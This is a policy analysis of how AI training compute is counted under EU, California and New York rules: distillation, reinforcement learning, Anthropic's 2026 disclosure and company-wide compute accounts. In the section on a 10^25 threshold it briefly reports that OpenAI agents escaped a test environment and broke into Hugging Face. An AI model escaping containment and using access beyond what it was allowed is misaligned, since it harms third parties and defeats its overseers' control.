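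Until someone runs those experiments, compute has a practical advantage because a company can estimate it before training, while a behavioural test needs a finished model. The Commission could keep the one-third test for planning and use behavioural tests in disputed cases, which its underlying rule on significant change already allows. It would first have to find those cases. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. B and C have each concluded that they are not providers, so they would have no reason to notify the Commission that their versions exist.

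## New York's distillation clause and the teacher model's compute

The EU's guidelines and the US export rule both address distillation by deciding which of the teacher's operations to add to the student's total. The RAISE Act, a bill on large AI models that New York's Legislature passed in June 2025, instead classified a student as a frontier model, without adding in the teacher's operations, if its teacher was a frontier model and the student cost enough to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the Legislature amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed this distillation clause.

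### The clause as passed

The original text of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The second was a model distilled from one of the first kind at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Developers were to estimate these costs from average US cloud prices, counting only the "final training run". At the rough 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations.

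Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said in a May 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that the clause was largely a response to DeepSeek. He wanted the bill to cover companies, especially overseas, that train cheaper models on the output of expensive ones, as well as the companies that develop the expensive models first. He said the bill would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, because its teacher was OpenAI's o1, which he estimated was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

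A future DeepSeek might also have been exempt from the bill's duties, which applied only to large developers. A large developer had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled a single model for $6 million was far below that total, but Bores pointed out that a company could reach it with twenty distillations at $5 million each.

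The table applies the original and amended texts to five cases, using the 2024 price. The invented teacher from the first section took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost about $84 million, so it would not have been a frontier model under the original text. The table instead uses a larger teacher that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations and cost $105 million. The students' totals exclude synthetic data.

| What the developer trains | Duties under the 2025 text? | Duties under the 2026 text? |
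|---|---|---|
| One $6 million student of another company's teacher | No | No |
| Twenty such students | Yes, for all twenty | No |
| One $67 million student (9.5 × 10^25) of another company's teacher | No | No |
| The same student and its teacher | Yes, for both | Yes, for the teacher |
| One model without a teacher, 1.2 × 10^26 and $84 million | No | Yes |

The clause would have mattered most for companies that already trained frontier models and sold smaller versions of them. It would have had little effect on a newcomer's first student model, even one that was expensive to train.

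The clause's wording also left room for dispute. The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". It didn't specify how to judge similarity or whether to compare size by total or active parameters. A developer whose teacher model only scored text written by the student could have argued that the method was reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning. And because the teacher had to be an ordinary frontier model, a model distilled from a student fell outside the definition.

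The $5 million could refer to the whole cost of the student model or only to the cost of distillation. Suppose a developer pretrains a model for $40 million, then fine-tunes it on a frontier model's answers for $50,000. If the fine-tuning is the final training run, the model is far below $5 million. Bores described the $5 million as money spent in the distillation process, which supports counting only the distillation. Under that reading, a student with 200 billion active parameters would have to train on about 6 trillion tokens of the teacher's output before the clause applied.

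Few models would have qualified at first on any reading of the clause. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB The RAISE Act* (2025) reports an estimate from OpenAI's o3-pro that probably no existing distilled model had cost more than $5 million, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. The model also forecast that about six companies besides the frontier developers would pass that figure by 2029. A chatbot's forecast is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the low cost of most distillation.

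The cost limit for student models was a late addition. In an earlier version from the New York State Senate, the $5 million figure appeared only in the definition of a large developer, so any distilled copy of a frontier model was also a frontier model, however little it cost. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post worried about a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and had an intern distil a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The fund's specialised models would probably not have counted towards the $100 million, but the worry was sound for a company that was already a large developer, because every small experiment with its own model's output would have produced another frontier model that needed its own safety protocol and test records.

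### What replaced it

In December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, with minimal changes, as Lapowsky (2025) reported for the news site Transformer. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources objected in particular to losing the distillation clause: "They just let China off the hook." Negotiations restored a few stricter provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the distillation clause. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

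In her approval message, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but the passage quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) doesn't mention distillation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes alignment with California as the answer to her concern. Aligning the bill with California's SB 53, which has no equivalent clause, would explain the removal without any judgement on the clause itself. Companies also had a reason to want matching laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed similar legislation in two large states, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

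The complaint that "similar or equivalent capabilities" lacked specificity was fair, but the replacement is hardly more specific. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53's counting sentence, which doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments dropped the distillation clause and the dollar test.

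Dropping the dollar test broadened the ordinary definition, because at the 2024 price a model needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. But the heavier duties depend on annual revenue above $500 million, not on compute spending. Lapowsky points out that a company could therefore build a powerful model and avoid those duties until it had enough customers.

New York's version could produce a different count from California's in two ways. It defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", as SB 1047 did, so New York could treat two subsidiaries that split a model's training as one developer. The amendments also let the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules as needed, a broad power that Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts with California's law. The department could use this power to decide whether a teacher model's text generation is part of the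 computing for the original training run. It would have more trouble counting the compute used to train the teacher, because a developer could reply that the Legislature repealed its clause on distillation.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation can save a student compute because the teacher supplies more information than ordinary text does. When a model trains on ordinary text, it sees one correct next token at each position. A teacher can supply a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's, training reduces one of these two errors:

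error on ordinary text = −log *q*(the token that appears)

error on the teacher's probabilities = −Σ *p*(token) × log *q*(token), summed over all tokens

For example, after the words "the doctor prescribed a", the teacher might give "drug" a probability of 40 percent, "diet" 10 percent and "bicycle" almost none. The student gets all these probabilities at once. To learn them from web text, it would need many similar sentences, because each contains only one continuation.

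Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, traces this form to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. She explains that with language models, distillation now often means prompting one model for outputs and training another on them. The student then gets text without the probabilities, but the text can contain worked solutions that the student would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

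Suppose a solution to a maths problem takes 5,000 tokens, and the hypothetical student, with its 200 billion active parameters, succeeds once in twenty attempts. Generating the attempts takes 4.0 × 10^16 operations and training on the successful one takes 6.0 × 10^15, for a total of 4.6 × 10^16. If the teacher supplies the solution, the student needs only the 6.0 × 10^15 for training, about an eighth as much. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters that solves the problem at the first attempt uses another 5.0 × 10^15, which brings the total to about a quarter of what the student would have used alone. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher to solve such problems.

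Real distillation campaigns can also use little compute. Toner cites a report by Anthropic that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. If we assume each exchange produced 3,000 tokens, the total is about 48 billion. Training the hypothetical student on all of them would take 5.8 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.1 percent of its pretraining compute.

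These calculations show how little compute distillation can take, but not how much ability it transfers. To measure that, a researcher would train two identical students with the same compute, only one of them with a teacher's help, and compare their scores. Toner's testimony contains no such comparison. The chip-hours in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* don't provide one either, because both methods compared there use a teacher. Toner concludes from public information that distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit, but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She writes that it lets a developer shorten or skip parts of training, but not copy an entire model.

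### Should the teacher's training count?

The argument for counting the teacher's compute is that compute thresholds are meant to find capable models, and a student can get abilities from compute that its own total leaves out. If a rule ignores the teacher, a developer can train a very large model, keep it private and sell a student that is below the threshold. The student may also be riskier than its teacher, since distilled models may inherit a frontier model's capabilities without its safeguards, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns.

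A threshold applies to each model separately, so a teacher's compute can count towards more than one student. Opponents can object that this counts one training run many times. If ten students learn from the invented teacher, its 1.2 × 10^26 operations add up to 1.2 × 10^27 across their totals, ten times what the developer performed. That would be a serious error in an estimate of national computing, but it doesn't inflate any single model's total. California already counts a shared pretraining run towards every model a developer builds from it, without difficulty. A rule only has to avoid counting the same run twice within one model's total, as the US export rule did.

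A better objection is that a company that buys text from another developer's model usually can't find out how much compute went into training that model. New York's clause reduced the problem, because the buyer needed to know only whether the teacher was a frontier model. The teacher's developer could state that in the report it already has to publish, without revealing the number of operations.

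Adding the teacher's training would also bring in models that few people would want to regulate. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 1.8 × 10^18 operations. If the tokens came from the hypothetical teacher, the small model's total would rise to 1.2 × 10^26, even if it had only learned to sort customer complaints. Toner notes that academics routinely distil commercial models for research. The resulting models would all exceed the threshold. New York's $5 million limit would have excluded almost all such models.

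How much of the teacher's ability a student inherits depends on the student's size, the data and the method, so adding all of the teacher's operations to the student's total overstates what most students can do. Adding a fraction would be more accurate only if somebody knew the right fraction. New York's clause avoided this problem by treating the teacher's compute as a reason to examine the student, without adding it to the student's total. That is the better design, though a usable version would need a limit in operations instead of dollars and a clearer definition of distillation. It would also need a lower spending requirement for developers to reach the companies Bores had in mind.

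In Congress, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which covers distillation but relies heavily on whether a company broke a service's terms of use. The Center for Data Innovation considers that definition too broad. As a rule for counting compute, it would miss developers that distil their own models, since they break nobody's terms. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way, according to Toner.

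### Counting only what the teacher generates

A compromise is to count the operations a teacher uses to produce data for the student, but not those used to train the teacher. The data is produced for a particular student, so the compute used to produce it does not need to be divided among many. A developer that runs its own teacher can record that compute, and one that buys text at least knows how many tokens it received.

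The weakness is that the amount of generation says little about how much the student learned. If the invented teacher wrote the 48 billion tokens in the calculation above, that took 4.8 × 10^22 operations, which would hardly change the student's total. If the teacher instead supplied probabilities for all 50 trillion tokens of the student's pretraining data, it would have to process every one of them:

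2 × 500 billion × 50 trillion = 5.0 × 10^25

Adding this to the student's pretraining and reinforcement learning gives 1.45 × 10^26, well over an American threshold. The other student would remain below it, even if the 48 billion tokens were carefully chosen solutions to hard problems and taught it more. Counting generation is still worthwhile because it stops a developer from moving large amounts of work into the teacher, but it doesn't close the distillation loophole.

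### The EU's exclusion and its limits

The EU has adopted roughly this compromise. Its guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but exclude "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" (parent models are teachers). The European Commission gives no reason for the exclusion. As with reward models, the exclusion is hardest to defend when a developer trains a teacher for one student and never uses it again.

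The exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A model can be its own parent when it trains on answers it generated earlier. Under a literal reading, the provider could then leave out all of the model's pretraining compute, because it was used to train the parent. The Commission can't have meant this, since the same annex requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The sensible reading is that the provider doesn't count the pretraining compute a second time for the parent.

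A harder conflict arises when the student reuses some of the teacher's weights. A developer can delete part of a large model and then use distillation to repair what remains. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a parent model but count the compute used to produce reused weights, and here both rules cover the same training run. The rule on weights should prevail, because the exclusion makes sense for a student trained only on the teacher's output, and this student also contains part of the teacher.

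The guidelines may also treat a provider's distilled version as the same model as its teacher. They list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, and they count any development by the same provider after the large pretraining run as part of the original model's lifecycle. For example, a student that used 9.0 × 10^24 operations, distilled from a teacher that used 1.2 × 10^25, is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 if another company trained the teacher. But if the same provider trained both and the student counts as a later stage of the teacher, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk.

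Whether the student is a later stage of the teacher probably depends on how the provider made it. A student that starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens has had its own large pretraining run, which begins a new lifecycle, but a cut-down copy of the teacher hasn't had one. The guidelines don't cover a student made by fine-tuning a third model on the teacher's answers, but it seems odd to call that student a stage of the teacher, because it got its pretraining from the third model.

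| How the student is made | Does the teacher's generation count? | Does the teacher's training count? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on private text from the teacher | Yes | No |
| Trained on public text from the teacher | No | No |
| Built from part of the teacher's weights | Yes, if the data is private | Yes, on the better reading |
| A later stage of the same provider's teacher | Yes, if the data is private | Yes, as part of the same model |

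The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines much more broadly. It advises that the compute count for a distilled or quantised version of a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must take into account the compute used to create the original. Smaller versions would then be general-purpose models whenever the original was one. The advice is right for quantisation, which stores the same weights in fewer bits, because the original training produced those weights.

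The text contradicts DLA Piper's advice when a company distils another company's model. The 10^23 test counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates "in the model", and training a teacher updates the teacher's parameters. The broader count for systemic risk explicitly excludes the teacher's training. DLA Piper may have drawn its advice from the passage on lifecycles, which mentions distillation and quantisation together, but that passage covers only a provider's development of its own model. A company that distils somebody else's model with 10^22 operations of its own is therefore below the 10^23 criterion, however large the teacher was. The Commission could still treat the student as a general-purpose model, but it would have to show from the student's abilities that the student performs a wide range of tasks competently.

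## Claude models below 10^26: what the 2026 disclosure shows

Developers in the United States rarely have to disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have mostly had to guess which models exceed 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. "In many cases they used considerably less," he added. Sam McCandlish said the same on X. According to IT之家, he acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic somewhat competitively, but considered the issue too important for continued secrecy.

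A Claude model below 10^26 isn't a frontier model under California's SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the report the law requires before a frontier model's release, though Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of another model. McCandlish expects that the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover more Claude models if American law used it, so some of them probably fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

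### What the figure may leave out

The statement gives an upper limit for a majority of the models, but doesn't name them or give a total for any one model. It also covers only released models, while Kaplan's charts include three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale.

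Anthropic later clarified on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That rules out the simplest explanation for the low figure, that it counts only pretraining. But the clarification as reported there doesn't mention synthetic data, discarded runs or the training of teacher models.

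How Anthropic treats successive versions could matter as much. 机器之心 describes the figure as the compute for a single training run, though this may be a paraphrase. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7.0 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further twice, using 2.0 × 10^25 each time. Each run is below 10^26, but under SB 53 the third version's total is 1.1 × 10^26, because the law adds the developer's later training to the original run. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models and replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably both continue pretraining old models this way.

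Nesov also suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly by distillation from Mythos, a larger Anthropic model. If he is right, a low total for Opus 4.8 would be unsurprising and a poor measure of the compute its abilities required. California wouldn't count the compute used to train Mythos towards that total either.

### Why outside estimates were too high

Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic had hinted at this in March 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars (reprinted in Willison 2025). That cost is consistent with compute below 10^26, since at Jack Clark's rough price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, which gave estimators a reason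 to raise their figures.

Nesov had guessed that pretraining for the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he revised his assumptions, and the parameter formula shows how much each change matters. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0 × 10^26

He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion:

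6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3 × 10^25

The total falls to about a quarter. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it, and using the smaller model roughly halves it again, because model size affects the total both directly and through the number of tokens.

Nesov estimated the model's size from the price Anthropic charges for generated text, since a larger model costs more to run. He also had to guess the chips' utilisation when generating text. He had assumed 60 to 70 percent and now thinks 40 percent is more likely. Lower utilisation makes each token more expensive to generate, so the same price implies a smaller model.

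Estimates based on hardware depend on the number format, because an H100 chip does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Nesov previously assumed 8-bit training on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, and now assumes 16-bit training on 25,000. The table applies the hardware formula to an 88-day run, and its last row uses a lower utilisation than Nesov's.

| Chips | Number format | Utilisation | Operations |
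|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8-bit | 40% | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 50,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 25,000 | 16-bit | 40% | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| 25,000 | 16-bit | 20% | 3.8 × 10^25 |

None of these assumptions is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of eight and fall on both sides of 10^26. A regulator looking for unreported frontier models would therefore learn little from outside estimates about any model within a few multiples of the threshold. The estimates are more useful for the largest models. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, guessed that Mythos has about 800 billion active parameters. At 60 tokens per active parameter, pretraining would take 2.3 × 10^26 operations. That is compatible with Kaplan's statement, which is about most models, not all, and Nesov also expects that Mythos and Fable exceeded 10^26.

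Nesov's revised figure for Opus covers only pretraining, while Anthropic's limit reportedly includes reinforcement learning, so comparing the two requires an estimate of reinforcement learning's share of the compute. If pretraining took 7.3 × 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning could have added at most 2.7 × 10^25, or 37 percent as much, before the model reached 10^26. If the two stages took equal amounts, pretraining must have taken less than 5 × 10^25.

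### How large reinforcement learning has become

In June 2025, laboratories generally used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, but this was already changing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI got a better model from less total compute by doing more post-training on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series as built on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone.

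The clearest figure comes from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that its model Composer 1.5 took more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the underlying model. Cursor had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model. If the new amount only just exceeded pretraining compute, the old amount was about 5 percent of it, so reinforcement learning went from a small share of training compute to the larger share within one product line. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, takes this as evidence that the same shift has happened at the leading laboratories. One company's programming model can't show that, and a laboratory that pretrains much larger models may still use a smaller share of its compute for reinforcement learning.

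If a company applied reinforcement learning to another provider's model, and that training made up more than half of the total training compute, the company would exceed the EU's one-third limit and become the provider of the resulting model.

### Whether generating attempts counts

Reinforcement learning in the hypothetical student model used 2.5 × 10^25 operations to generate attempts and 1.0 × 10^25 to learn from them, so a count limited to updating the weights would leave out most of that compute.

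SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning. The better reading includes the compute used to generate attempts, because a model can't do reinforcement learning without producing them. A developer could argue that the law is about modifications to a model and that only updates modify it, but the law names reinforcement learning itself as the thing to count.

In the EU, the compute used to generate attempts probably doesn't count when a provider checks whether a model is general-purpose, but it does count towards the total for systemic risk. The guidelines' rule on synthetic data also supports including it in that total, even when the attempts are discarded, because attempts are unpublished data that a model generates for training.

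For the student, the two counts are 7.0 × 10^25 and 9.5 × 10^25, both below 10^26. The gap between the counts widens if the developer does more reinforcement learning in the same proportions and leaves pretraining at 6.0 × 10^25.

| Reinforcement learning | Total with updates only | Total with generation |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 7.0 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^25 |
| Equal to pretraining | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
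| Twice the example | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Four times the example | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

With generation included, the student passes the threshold after about 14 percent more reinforcement learning. The developer could quadruple the reinforcement learning before reaching the threshold if only updates counted. The Claude figure is ambiguous in the same way, because the reported clarification doesn't specify whether "RL" includes generation. If "RL" excludes generation, a Claude model with the student's proportions and a stated total just under 10^26 would have taken about 1.36 × 10^26 with generation counted.

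There is good reason to count generation, because reinforcement learning seems to have added a lot to models' abilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. This timing is weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but it counts against a rule that treats this stage as adding nothing.

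### Missing compute and better algorithms

A highly capable model's training compute may total less than 10^26 operations because the count leaves out work that contributed to the model, or because the count is complete and the developer needed fewer operations.

The student model's training compute is 9.5 × 10^25 without synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. A legislature that wants to cover the student can therefore fix the omission by specifying that synthetic data counts.

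No counting rule can correct for changes in how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If such methods let a developer match the abilities of the student and its teacher with a third of the compute at every stage, the student's total would fall from 1.05 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^25. Even on the broadest count, which includes the teacher's training, the total would be 7.5 × 10^25, still below 10^26.

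McCandlish believes that Claude's recent gains in ability come largely from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Soon after California enacted SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models under 10^26.

OpenAI's figures also point to a change in 2026. The company published the prediction error of 13 pretrained models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The error, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of the acceleration, so the curve doesn't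 isolate the effect of algorithms.

The Claude disclosure doesn't isolate it either, because Anthropic's low totals could come from efficient methods, from large teacher models whose training Anthropic didn't count, or from both. Full totals for a few models, broken down by stage and with the teachers listed separately, would do much to settle this. If those totals were still below 10^26, McCandlish's explanation would be hard to dispute. Anthropic could give these figures to a regulator in confidence.

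If he is right, lawmakers have to change the threshold or measure something else, such as ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a common scale of ability without assuming how ability grows with training compute, so a regulator could use it to check whether compute still predicts ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining error. Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that this error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit based on that error alone would miss reinforcement learning, just as a count of pretraining compute alone does.

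### A threshold of 10^25, and the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the law's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for laws on large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see other developers' figures. That is plausible if the effect is measured by the number of models covered. But a company with a model above 10^26 is already a frontier developer and would mainly have to publish more reports, while one whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations would become a frontier developer for the first time.

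McCandlish also argued that relying on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold, but that threshold may not refer to compute. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurt nobody could fall short regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

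The political response to the incident also suggests that compute wasn't the main obstacle. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill also had a threshold of 10^26, so it wouldn't have helped if the models' compute had been the only problem. The Governor of California now recommends wider incident reporting, which would directly address a narrow definition of incidents. A threshold of 10^25 would help only if the OpenAI models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the incident would still have to meet the definition.

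A better argument for 10^25 is that a lower threshold partly makes up for more efficient training and makes many counting disputes irrelevant. The full-size student is above 10^25 whether the developer counts only pretraining or everything, including the teacher's training. The remaining disputes would concern models about a tenth of its size, where the stakes are presumably lower.

A threshold of 10^25 wouldn't stay effective for long, however. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. If California adopted the 10^25 threshold in January 2027, then by spring 2028 a developer could stay below it while training a model that would have taken 10^26 operations when the law changed.

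Growing budgets would push many ordinary models over the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI mentions raising thresholds over time as one way to deal with such numbers, but more efficient training is a reason to lower them. A single threshold can't be both raised and lowered, so a low one would work best as a first filter, with light duties for every model above it and heavier ones for those that test as highly capable.

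LessWrong commenters worried most about what the disclosure meant for international agreements. backslashN was concerned about Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms while governments monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller, unmonitored clusters would become dangerous sooner. Another commenter added that secret projects would be easier and a pause in development shorter. Nesov was less alarmed, arguing that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That would require 20,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent utilisation for almost five months, which is hard to hide. A 10^25 run would require 2,000 chips for the same time.

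## Proposals to count a company's compute instead of a model's

When researchers find a way to train a model with a third of the operations, the experiments that led to it usually aren't counted in any model's total. This omission matters more now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the weeks before the disclosure, several researchers had proposed counting all the computing a company does over a period and sorting it by purpose.

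If the hypothetical developer trains both the teacher and the student within one year, its total for the year is 2.25 × 10^26 operations, and nobody has to decide whether the discarded synthetic data should count toward the student. Training a second student in the same way from the same teacher raises the total by 1.05 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^26. Adding up model totals that each include the teacher would give 4.5 × 10^26, because that counts the teacher's training twice. The company's total is also the same whether a coding version is treated as a new model or a later stage of an old one.

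The count still needs a set time period. A developer that trains the teacher in December and the student from January uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations in one year and 1.05 × 10^26 in the next, so it stays under a yearly threshold of 1.5 × 10^26 in both. The proposals sort compute by purpose because a raw total mostly measures how big a company is. Answering customers' questions takes a lot of computing but doesn't make any model more capable.

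*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes company-wide compute accounts as a first step towards "pacing", meaning action to delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland argues that delaying training runs isn't enough, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms while a run waited for approval, and the run could then use all the improvements at once. Other countries or companies might steal the improvements in the meantime. He also argues that nearly every other restriction depends on company-wide accounts, because without them a company could break the restriction on chips that nobody monitors.

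Companies could build such accounts partly from existing records. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that many large companies already log which projects use their computing. It has called for common standards so that outsiders can compare the main items across industries.

### Dean and Larsen's accounts

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce the figures. The company would log everything its chips do, in chip-hours, under four headings: research and development, running models for customers, running models for its own use, and monitoring. Every entry would record the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the company would also log the owner, the code and data, any AI agents the job started, and any agent that started the job. When a model runs for a customer, the company would log the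 account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the exchange feeds into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has agreed not to retain that customer's data.

Counting chip-hours avoids the need to estimate utilisation, the least reliable input to the hardware formula. An hour counts the same whether the chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed or 20 percent. But chips differ, so the company has to convert them to a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100, and publish the ratios. Those ratios depend on the work, since a chip that is twice as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers may be three times as fast with 8-bit ones.

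The accounts are meant to cover all the compute a company uses, and they list idle chips separately, including spares and new racks that haven't started work. Compute that belongs to another company is harder to include. If the student's developer pays another company to generate its synthetic data, the seller records those 1.0 × 10^25 operations in its own accounts as serving a customer. Dean and Larsen say external compute and wrongly classified work are among the gaps that worry them most, and they recommend that companies explicitly state in each report that they used neither.

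People and AI systems would classify the logged work together. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes. The compute used for failed experiments, discarded synthetic data, training a teacher model, and generating attempts in reinforcement learning would therefore all count.

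They illustrate the result with two example reports, whose figures don't describe any real company.

| Use of compute | No limit | Compute moved away from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
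| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work accounts for 66 percent of compute in the first example and 20 percent in the second, because customers' exchanges count once the company trains on them or on paraphrases of them.

A company might publish such a report every two weeks. It would include the methods, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects classified as other research. The company would draw these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category belongs under capabilities, 30 independent draws have a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth does, the chance is 45 percent, but in the second example that error is just 0.2 percent of the company's compute. The sample should therefore expose any large error,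 provided that readers can recognise a misclassified project from the company's own description.

### What the auditor can establish

An independent auditor would then verify the report. Lifland divides this job into checking that the compute the auditor can see went where the company claims, and checking that there is no other compute. The second task is harder to finish, because complete records for one data centre don't show what compute the company has elsewhere.

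Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a limit on capabilities work would give companies a strong reason to misreport how much they do. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent despite that incentive. This is an estimate of what an audit could achieve, not the result of one. If the 6 percent refers to the company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than it reported and a looser margin than the EU's 30 percent. If it refers to the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16 percent.

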